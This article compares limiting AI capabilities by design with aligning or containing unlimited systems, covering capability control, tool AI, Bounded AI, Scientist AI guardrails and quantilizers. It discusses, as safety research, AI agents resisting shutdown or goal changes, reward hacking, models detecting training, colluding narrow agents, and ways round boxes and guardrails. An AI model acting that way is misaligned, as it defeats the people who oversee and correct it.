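# Limiting AI capabilities by design, compared with aligning or containing unlimited systems

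## The two strategies and the two speeds of takeoff

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through error or by pursuing aims their makers would reject. Developers have two broad strategies for making very capable systems safe. They can limit a system's abilities, for instance by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training data or by stopping its growth at a set level. Or they can let its abilities grow without limit and rely on its goals, or on barriers around it, for safety.

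A *design limit* is a bound on what an AI system can do that comes from how developers build or train it. An *unlimited system* is one whose developer sets no upper bound on its capability. *Alignment* means making a system's goals and behaviour acceptable to the people responsible for it, and *containment* means restricting its access to the world, whatever its goals and abilities. Limiting a system means giving up benefits that a competitor who ignores the limit may gain. The safety of an unlimited system depends entirely on its alignment or containment, and nobody has yet tried either at the levels of ability such a system could reach.

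Which strategy works better may also depend on the speed of *takeoff*, the passage from AI that matches human researchers to AI far beyond them. If takeoff lasts years, people can find and correct mistakes along the way, but a limit on capabilities must also hold for years. If it lasts months, people get few chances to correct anything.

### Models and agents

Most of the leading AI systems are language models, which developers train in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error slightly. The average error on unseen text is the *pretraining loss*, and lower is better. Because the text comes from every field, a model that predicts it well has picked up a great many facts and skills. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, the model makes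 attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The score can reward a polite answer, a correct proof or a program that runs.

*Generality* is competence across many kinds of task. A chess program has almost none, while a model that can draft a contract, debug code and explain a chemical reaction has a good deal. An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. The ability to plan does not by itself make a system an agent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a series of essays on the alignment problem, gives the example of a language model that writes a decent business plan on request. The model need not have chosen its words by predicting their effects and comparing those effects with other outcomes.

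Carlsmith nonetheless expects agents to be the default, because AI companies want systems that can run a week-long coding project or a whole firm, and such work requires planning and follow-through. He adds that agency could appear unintentionally, even in a model trained only to predict text. A developer who wants a system without agency therefore has to check for it as well as avoid designing it in.

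Safety researchers worry more about agents than about other systems because of *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will probably pursue them whatever its final goal is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent whose goal lies some way in the future is more likely to achieve it if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if it does not value its own survival. It is also more likely to achieve the goal if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to resist changes to its aims. Money, computing power and influence also help, so power in general is useful for a very wide range of goals.

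Bostrom pairs this with his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent system, one that reasons far better than humans, might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. If both theses hold, greater intelligence does not by itself lead to better goals, and even a silly goal gives a system a reason to gain power.

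The argument shows that an agent would have a reason to seek power, but not that this reason would outweigh its other reasons. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own final goals so that others will trust its promises. Carlsmith develops the point with the example of an employee who could try to steal from her company by hacking into its payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under another name. The money would be useful for nearly anything she might want. Whether she tries to steal it depends on how much she likes her present job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

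Carlsmith thinks earlier writers could skip this weighing because they imagined an AI that could take over the world easily and by many routes. The risk of failure would not deter such a system, and if its values ruled out one route, it could take another. For weaker systems, the details of the situation matter, so developers can intervene in several places.

### Bostrom's division and his verdict

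Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the usual starting point for sorting those interventions. The book treats the developer's position as a version of the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party wants another to act on its behalf but cannot be sure that it will. Bostrom sorts the solutions into *capability control*, which limits what the AI can do, and *motivation selection*, which gives it goals that serve human interests. He holds that developers must have one or the other in place before a system becomes superintelligent. John Danaher, summarising the argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains that afterwards the system might have such an advantage over humanity that nobody could constrain it.

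Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 13*, written for an online reading group on the book, describes four forms of capability control. *Boxing* minimises the system's interaction with the outside world, but a system must interact with somebody to be useful, and small leaks are hard to close. *Incentive methods* arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest. For example, a developer might discount future rewards so steeply that a long-range plot is never worth the short-term risk of detection. *Stunting* limits the system's abilities or its access to information. It is hard to find a level at which the system is both safe and useful, and a strong reasoner may infer a great deal from little information. *Tripwires* are tests that run without the system's knowledge and shut it down if its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its processing crosses some boundary.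 A developer can add bait to expose a system with bad intentions.

*Superintelligence 20*, a later instalment of the same reading guide, reports that Bostrom sees capability control as a short-term measure and expects that people will at some point want to select the motivations of their AIs. One reason is that a superintelligent system would eventually get past any barrier. Grace adds that even if a boxed or stunted superintelligence never escapes, its owners cannot safely use it to the full, and sooner or later someone less careful will build an unconstrained system that overtakes it. On this view, capability control resembles a slowdown of AI research, in that it gives people time to look for a solution but does not provide one. Grace also thinks this may be too gloomy, since a controlled system might still do enough useful work to help humanity reach a more stable position.

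The verdict is weaker against design limits than it looks, because it groups stunting with boxing. Boxing puts a barrier around a system that may be arbitrarily capable. Stunting limits the system itself, so if it works, any barrier has less capability to hold back. The argument that a superintelligence will find its way out therefore counts against boxing, but it has little bearing on a system whose developer stopped well short of superintelligence. Grace's worry about a careless competitor applies fully to both.

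### Capabilities, environment and goals

Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* offers a cleaner division. An agent's capabilities and environment determine which options it has, and its goals determine which one it takes. Limiting an AI acts on its capabilities, containing it acts on its environment, and aligning it acts on its goals, as the example of the employee who might rob her company shows.

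| What changes | Measure | The employee | An AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Design limit | She does not know how to break into the payment system | Its training left out the methods of computer intrusion |
| Environment | Containment | Her computer has no connection to the payment system | It runs on machines with no internet access |
| Goals | Alignment | She would not steal even if she could | Its training gave it goals that rule out intrusion |

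The measures in the first two rows don't change what she wants. Even if she wants to steal, the money is safe as long as she doesn't know how to hack or the connection stays closed. The third measure doesn't limit her abilities or access, so the money is safe only if she is honest. The first measure fails if she learns to hack, the second if a colleague plugs in a cable, and the third if the company has misjudged her.

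Some of Bostrom's methods belong partly to more than one row. Incentives act on the environment, but they give a weaker assurance than containment because an agent under good incentives could still do harm and merely has a reason not to. A tripwire that measures ability helps to enforce a design limit, while one that monitors conduct is part of a system's containment. Information is the hardest to classify. Leaving it out of training is a design limit, because what a model absorbs in training becomes part of the model, but closing the connections the model could use to look it up is containment. A developer who removes dangerous biology from the training text and then gives the model a search engine has applied the design limit without the containment.

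Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, divides the capability side further in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes an agent's intelligence (how well it picks which hypotheses to test), its knowledge, and its control (the actions its permissions, tools and physical access allow). He concludes that restricting control and knowledge does more for safety than limiting intelligence. He bases this partly on a simulation in which a more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses but takes just as long to test each one, an assumption that partly explains why intelligence adds only modest value. The distinction is still useful because "design limit" covers both a model that is weak at everything and one that is brilliant but ignorant of virology, and an argument for one may not apply to the other.

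Carlsmith defines a full superintelligence as a system vastly better than humans at every cognitive task. A limit that keeps a system below that standard on some task therefore prevents superintelligence and cannot be a way of making one safe. He still counts the control of capabilities as important, because he thinks the most plausible route to safe superintelligence draws heavily on the work of lesser systems: narrow ones, non-agentic ones, and ones around the human level. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is too weak to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place, but strong enough to improve human competence radically. A developer might use design limits to stay there for a while. Some people favour limits as a lasting policy and would keep AI there, while others see them as a stage on the way to alignment and intend to move on.

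The measures can also be combined. Human societies prevent theft both with locks and by teaching children that stealing is wrong, and Carlsmith expects a similar mixture to remain useful for AI, especially for systems short of superintelligence. Advocates of the two strategies disagree mostly about which measure to rely on when the others fail.

### How long a takeoff lasts

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes takeoff loosely as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for its having happened are generally ambiguous. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the clock. In *Superintelligence* a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, worked with a similar picture in 2008. As Luuk quotes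 him, once self-improvement passes a critical point it reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". (Weeks, oddly, fall between two of Bostrom's bands.)

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, based on the economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, output takes more than two decades to double, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be unprecedented in modern economic history. It counts as slow because the four-year doubling comes first, which gives the world a few years of extraordinary growth as a warning before growth becomes faster still.

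AI Impacts looked for past jumps that would fail this test, where world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of Neolithic world output are very rough, but the record contains no modern precedent for a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's standard.

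His test does not measure how long AI takes to go from human-level research to superintelligence. AI might first double world output over four years, and one developer's AI might then go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in six months. That would count as slow under Christiano's definition, but six months is very little time for someone who has to decide whether an alignment method still works on the newest model. Output can also lag behind capability, because a developer may have a system long before it is used across the economy.

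Calendar time is the more useful measure for choosing between limited and unlimited systems, because it determines how long people have for testing, correction and agreement. A *fast takeoff* here means one lasting months or less, and a *slow takeoff* means one lasting years or longer. This follows a common recent usage rather than the older one. A six-month takeoff is fast by this definition, but Bostrom would have called it moderate, and Luuk, who counts anything from months to years as slow, would call it slow. Bostrom's moderate range is split between the two categories, so an argument that he or Yudkowsky made about a takeoff of days does not necessarily hold for one of several months, in which people could at least run experiments and change their plans.

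By late 2026, AI developers already face this choice. Luuk observes that AI agents call software tools, browse the web and execute code on their own, and he considers the matter urgent because they are spreading rapidly. In 2025, Carlsmith judged that agents could already plan, act on their plans and aim at outcomes in the world, at least in weak forms. Anyone who trains and releases such an agent has to decide what to leave out of its training, what goals to give it, and which accounts and networks to let it use.

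## Systems built without agency or generality

A developer can choose not to build a general agent. Proposals of this kind go back to 2012. Some leave out the system's ability to act, some limit its range of skills, and one tries to avoid giving it goals.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed *tool AI* in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected advanced AI to be a general agent that acts on its own and reshapes the world to suit its objectives. Safety would then depend on giving it the right objectives. Karnofsky thought AI was more likely to develop into something like Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user.

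*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the core of Karnofsky's argument. Agents and tools both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out the action. A tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the recommended action, its likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives that scored well. Karnofsky held that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software and choose which second step to install. The tool version contains no instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect its summaries to be deceptive, and he considered a wrong answer an ordinary error, like a bad route from a mapping program.

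Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, published the same year, argues that users can easily check a route because they know beforehand which features matter, such as time and distance. A plan to cure a disease has too many consequences for anyone to read through, so the program has to select which ones to report. Selecting well requires a good model of what people care about, and building that model is a large part of the alignment problem the tool was meant to avoid.

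Another weakness has since appeared in chatbots. A chatbot that only answers questions fits Karnofsky's description of a tool, since a person reads the output and decides what to do with it, but such chatbots still flatter their users. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, traced this to reinforcement learning on human approval, in which text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true. The developer left out the step that executes an action, but training still selected the system's answers for their effect on people. Karnofsky's separation therefore has to apply to training as well as to the finished program.

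### Services and the triple intersection

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended the idea from a single program to an economy of programs, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Mateusz summarises a *service* as something that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document would be a service. An agent, by contrast, pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period.

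Drexler argued that a large collection of services could have general ability even if no single service did. If no existing service covered a task, a service that develops other services could build one for it. AI research could then speed up without any single system rewriting itself. A translation service might need wide knowledge of the world, but it would not need a long-term plan, and its job would end when it delivered the text. People would decide which services to combine and for what purpose.

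In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a rule covering both designs. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he wants governments to prevent anyone from building a system with all three, partly by capping computation. The examples in this table come from *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay published online.

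| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | Low | Low | High |
| Passive "oracle" that answers questions | Low | High | High |
| AGI | High | High | High |

Aguirre considers systems with only one of the properties the least problematic. He sees those with two as more useful but riskier, and expects managing them to take major effort. He compares tools to a chainsaw, which can do terrible damage but does not set out to injure anyone, and AGI to a pet tiger.

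The rule allows developers to combine several AI components with ordinary software, provided that no component comes close to AGI. The combined system might still be highly general and highly capable, which are two of the three properties, so its safety depends on keeping the third, autonomy, low. Aguirre wants people to make the key decisions in such a system. For whatever autonomy remains, he asks for a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof that the program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can already produce such proofs for short programs and simple properties, but extending them to large AI models is still a goal. Aguirre says only that society might be able to manage powerful tools.

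### Bounded AI

Bounded AI, the proposal in Mateusz's post, allows agents but restricts what they are good at. The post describes a space with one dimension for each capability. Systems above one threshold in this space would deliver a significant share of the benefits people hope to get from superintelligence. Systems above a higher threshold could cause a catastrophe, because their effects would have no limit and nobody could interrupt them. The proposal aims for the region between the two thresholds, which the post calls the Goldilocks Zone. It resembles Carlsmith's sweet spot, except that systems in this zone would be deliberately designed to be very strong at some tasks and weak at others. The post presents the zone's existence as a conjecture.

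A developer might try to limit generality in, for example, a laboratory assistant for drug research. The assistant must be able to understand the literature, use search tools, propose candidate chemicals from what it finds, and design and correct experiments on cells or organoids (small lab-grown tissues that mimic an organ). It must not have a good model of human psychology and social dynamics, which would help it persuade people, or the computer engineering skills to copy itself to other machines. A person or a non-AI program checks each experiment before it runs. Mateusz argues that pretraining for drug research does not need to include knowledge of politics or society.

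The same exercise works less well for a software engineer. The post would require the system to be skilled at software engineering but unable to introduce vulnerabilities deliberately, yet a programmer who can find and fix a security hole already knows most of what it takes to make one. The post calls a domain *high-risk* when the beneficial capabilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones. Its examples include self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy. The zone may therefore be narrowest, or missing, in fields where people badly want AI.

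Bounded AI also requires its developers to understand the domain well enough to predict what a system could do there. The post rules out domains where the risks are large and understanding is poor, including the automation of alignment research. An assistant could still do subtasks that people can reliably check. This exclusion is a drawback for anyone who, like Carlsmith, hopes systems short of superintelligence will do much of the work of making superintelligence safe.

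### How Scientist AI works

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his co-authors propose Scientist AI, a design that limits agency while keeping breadth and intelligence. They argue that an AI needs three "pillars of agency" to escape human control, so removing one would prevent most such cases. The pillars are intelligence, *affordances* (the ability to act in the world) and *goal-directedness* (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI limits affordances to giving probabilities as answers and tries to eliminate goal-directedness. Limiting both gives some protection if one limit turns out to be incomplete.

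The first component is a *world model*, which proposes theories to explain a set of observations. Each theory is a set of statements about cause and effect, in ordinary or formal language. The model weights them by Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a theory given the data is proportional to its probability before the data multiplied by the probability the theory assigns to those data. In symbols, with τ for a theory and D for the data:

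P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

The second component, the *inference machine*, answers questions. It takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates the probability that Y is right, by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(Y | X, τ)

The full sum is usually far too large to compute, so a neural network learns to approximate it. For any question, the data and the starting probabilities fix a single correct output. A system that always gave this output could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real network only approximates the correct output, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats the remaining errors as an important part of the research.

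In later work, the question-answering part is called the *Predictor*, and an *Explainer* proposes the statements that the Predictor reasons with. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, describes how the training would differ from a language model's. Developers would enter direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematics into the training data as facts, and everything else as a record of who said it, where and when. A prediction about global temperatures would become "this source predicted that", and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether the prediction is true. This is meant to make the Predictor explain human writing instead of imitating it, so that it does not absorb the goals and deceptions the writing contains.

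Training must also satisfy *consequence-invariance*, which means that no part of the training signal may depend on what the Predictor's outputs cause. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to forecast the result correctly. He can predict a loss and then throw the game. To remove this incentive, training scores the Predictor only on how well it fits a fixed dataset. Developers also may not choose between versions by comparing their accuracy after release, because that would favour a version whose predictions had helped cause the outcomes they predicted. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked.

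### The guardrail and the safety argument

The Predictor can also act as a *guardrail*, a check that blocks an output or action when the estimated risk is too high. In LawZero's example, a user enters the claim that a certain procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates how likely harm is if it releases the figure and if it withholds it. Suppose releasing it carries a 30% chance of harm. That is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the user receives only a symbol meaning "no prediction".

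Scientist AI can run the same check on another company's agent. When the agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and the surrounding software blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Scientist AI is limited by design, but the agent is only contained. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the agent it checks, since a cleverer agent could find a way round it. To guard the strongest agents, a developer would therefore have to improve the Predictor as those agents improved.

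An average over theories can hide a serious risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If that member is in the minority, a vote may approve a disastrous action. Following the most worried member would be safe but would block almost everything. As a compromise, they propose finding the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, and using its harm estimate as the bound.

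Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and put the chance of harm at 1%, 5% and 90%. The weighted average is about 11%, which is below a threshold of 20% and would allow the action. The rule instead multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts and selects the theory with the largest product. The products are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.09, so the rule selects the third theory and blocks the action. The selected theory's product is always at least as large as the true theory's, so if the true theory is also the most probable one, the selected theory must predict at least as much harm as the true one. With enough independent observations, the true theory becomes the most probable, provided that it was among the candidates. With too few, the bound can fail, and the result does not specify how many are enough.

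A guardrail is of little use if training produces a Predictor that misleads people about harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability of this outcome in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They group possible Predictors by their training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group at the start, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a million and C were a hundred, that probability would be at most one in ten thousand.

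Those figures are illustrative, because the paper argues that R and C are small but measures neither. R should be small because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many linked questions, which random errors would almost never cause it to do. C should be small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences.

The rarity of misleading Predictors would prove little by itself, since accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random networks and training still produces them. Comparing only Predictors with equal error deals with part of this problem, but the argument still depends mostly on C being small. A small C requires that nothing else in the training favours Predictors that mislead, and only experiments could show whether that is true of a large network. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might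 hold beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations. They also specify what the sorting of training text must achieve, but do not supply a finished algorithm for it. The proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as showing no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be right about the Predictor, but a guardrail still makes the system less useful. The withheld answer about the toxin was accurate, and a guardrail with a cautious threshold will also withhold accurate answers from people who meant no harm.

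### What LawZero has built and measured

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and its resources have grown quickly. By July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff, according to Martin Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). That month LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI. In September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, as LawZero (2026) reported.

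LawZero has not yet published results from a working Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' systems. The 2025 plan was to make an early guardrail by fine-tuning an existing leading model, or training it further for this one job. This is quicker than starting from scratch, but the guardrail would inherit any human-like habits from that model, and the strong safety claims apply to a Predictor trained from the beginning on sorted data.

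The experiment on LawZero's research page tested ordinary language models, not Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off some signals or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with between 8 and 32 billion weights could often answer perfectly. Developers sometimes switch off signals in the same way during training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to tell from its internal activity that it is being trained. That would make it harder to judge a model by its behaviour during training.

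An independent experiment by Peter Potash (2026), reported in *Latent Coherence*, comes closer. Scientist AI's training penalises inconsistent probabilities, and Potash tested whether current models are consistent without that penalty. Suppose a model reads a news source's record and estimates a 70% chance that the source is careful. It also estimates that a claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 40% likely if the source is careless. Its direct estimate for the claim should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. Potash asked seven models such questions in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another.

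The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave answers that differed from those implied by their own responses by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning did not make a model more consistent. In all seven models, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so a guardrail could use inconsistency as a warning sign even when nobody knows the right answer.

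General models can therefore come close to one of the properties LawZero wants without being trained by its method. The main remaining reason to build Scientist AI is its lack of goals, and a consistency test cannot detect goals. Potash also kept the true probabilities between 10% and 90%, whereas a guardrail against catastrophe has to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, which is much harder to test.

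### Pressure back towards agency

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will beat tools at most of what people want from AI. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, while an agent can act immediately and thousands of times over. Branwen also argued that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that cannot make these choices.

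Karnofsky's forecast has held up poorly against this argument. Bengio writes that developers now routinely train their most advanced models to use software tools and complete tasks in the outside world. A rule against agents would also be hard to word. Mateusz warns that developers could technically comply with a tools-only rule while building something close to an agent, such as a program whose user clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day without reading.

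Aguirre replies that people may lose surprisingly little by staying with tools, since good ones would help existing biologists and physicists work faster. He grants that cures for some diseases would come later and calls this a real drawback, but he thinks waiting is worth it because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits once someone had found a safe way to obtain them. He is considering what humanity as a whole should want, while a single company that expects its rivals to build agents faces different incentives.

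Bounded AI and the guardrail avoid the objection in part by leaving the work to agents. The objection is harder to avoid when Scientist AI is itself the researcher, because a Predictor trained on fixed data cannot choose its own experiments. LawZero's answer is to have separate, auditable code around the Predictor choose them, and to record the results as data for a later round of training. People can then inspect the part of the system that acts as an agent, but the safety proof does not cover that part.

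A user could do the same on purpose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer and puts the result into the next question. The Predictor still has no goal, but the loop as a whole has one, along with the means to act and all of the Predictor's intelligence. The proposed defence is for the guardrail to check every question and answer, which should stop a request for a toxin. A plan that does damage through many small steps would be harder to catch, since each step may carry little risk. Anyone who obtains the model's weights can also run it without the guardrail. Bengio and his co-authors accept that technical measures alone will not be enough and also call for legislation and treaties.

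Services raise the same difficulty without a central predictor. One that writes persuasive messages, one that finds weaknesses in software and one that plans projects could together do what none of them could do alone. The source of the danger depends on whether the services have goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that narrow agents with complementary skills might collude at people's expense if that helped each of them. If Drexler's services have no goals beyond the task in hand, they would have nothing to gain from colluding, and the danger would come from a person or program that combined them. A developer who tests each service separately would miss both dangers, so a limit on agency or generality has to apply to the assembled system too. LawZero has not settled this for its own design, since it has a proof for only one Predictor and leaves groups of them to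 future work.

### Evidence on narrow and general systems

Bounded AI works only if a system can be excellent at one kind of task while remaining poor at another. Mateusz's post based part of its case on the failures of general models in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 answered doctoral-level science questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly, even after being told how. Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports, failed to add four-digit numbers. The o1 models were also worse than the older GPT-4o at some language tasks, which suggested a trade-off between skills. Mateusz cautioned that such gaps might close.

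Treating a weakness in a general model as a safety measure is risky because the next version may not have it. The early-2025 failures were accidents of how those models turned out, but a developer must be able to maintain a design limit deliberately.

Specialised systems provide better support. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and Mateusz counts it as an existing example of Bounded AI. It is also a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it makes predictions and people decide what to do with them. Keep The Future Human adds systems that recognise speech or images, model scientific data or play games. These outperform people at their particular tasks, but their narrowness may make them weak in unusual cases.

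These successes show that a system can be very capable without being general, but AlphaFold's task is unusually well defined. It produces one kind of output, which scientists can compare with a measured protein structure. The drug-research assistant would have to read papers, use a web browser, plan a series of experiments and work out why one had failed. Nobody has shown that a system can do all of this well while remaining poor at persuasion and computer intrusion.

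*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests one way to try building a narrow system. A general but non-agentic AI could write training examples for a single field, and developers could train the narrow system on those examples alone. They would choose the field so that the system never gains the expertise it would need to escape. The system might be superhuman in that field. Until someone builds one, a developer who wants a drug-research assistant will probably start from a general language model, which already has many of the abilities the narrow system is meant to lack, and try to remove them.

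## Systems built to optimise less strongly

A developer can also keep a system's abilities but limit how hard it searches for the plan with the highest score. The score is usually an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Fairly high scores tend to go with good results, but the very highest often come from plans that exploit flaws in the measure, which is called *reward hacking*. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Ryan Carey describes an agent that learned to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. A system that searches less hard is less likely to find such a plan, but also less likely to find an unusually good one.

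### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015 as an alternative to a maximiser, which always picks the highest-scoring plan. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a set of possible plans with a probability for each. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, suggests weighting each plan by how likely a person is to carry it out. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what a person might do. With q = 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to plans a person might have tried.

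A maximiser tasked with making money on the stock market would crash the market if that made the most money. A quantilizer whose base distribution is the behaviour of human traders would very rarely do so, because hardly any of them try it. Similarly, a quantilizer will seldom attempt the power-seeking that instrumental convergence predicts if its base distribution makes it improbable enough.

Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. A plan below the cut has Q(a) = 0. The plans above it keep their relative proportions, but their probabilities used to add up to q and must now add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each by q. For every plan, then:

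Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm a plan does that the score leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives:

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected harm. The quantilizer therefore does at most 1/q times as much harm on average as the base distribution, even if the developer doesn't know what the harms are.

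Suppose one plan in a million is catastrophic under the base distribution, and q is 0.01. In the worst case, every catastrophic plan scores in the top 1%. Those plans then make up one in 10,000 of the plans that remain, so the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 10,000 per decision. Over 10,000 decisions these bounds add up to 100%, so they no longer limit the total risk. Even if the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 63%, compared with about 1% for a person making the same number of decisions.

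A quantilizer that chooses each step separately can raise the risk of a harm that takes several steps by much more than the risk of a harm that takes one. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and a person takes each of them one time in a thousand. The person would take all three once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take each action 100 times as often, with a probability of 10%, and so take all three once in a thousand attempts, a million times as often as the person. This is one way to understand Taylor's finding, which MIRI reports, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A developer can restore the factor of 100 by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, but the system then selects from the top 1% once instead of three times, so it gains less.

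### What the quantilizer's guarantee assumes

The bound is useful only if catastrophic plans are very rare in the base distribution. If one plan in a thousand drawn from it is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose a catastrophic plan 10% of the time. MIRI's summary also notes that an agent content with good-enough results might build a maximiser to get them. A quantilizer avoids this if delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. That assumption was safer in 2015 than it is now that people routinely hand work to AI agents.

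The derivation also required that c(a) never be negative, meaning the score may overrate a plan but not underrate it. Otherwise, large hidden harms and benefits could cancel out in the base distribution's average while the quantilizer selected only the harmful plans. Carey proves that the guarantee still holds if the score underrates plans by no more than a fixed amount. If the score can err by any amount in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

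*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains a related result about an agent that visits every state, lists those where the reward it observes is above a threshold, and then settles in one of them at random. If false rewards are rare enough, the agent's average loss is close to zero. For example, a robot that receives inflated rewards only in the shower will probably settle somewhere else.

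Carey tested quantilizers on three simple tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. In another, a car had to escape a valley quickly, but its score measured how far to the right it was. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three, and the quantilizers did better at the intended task. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

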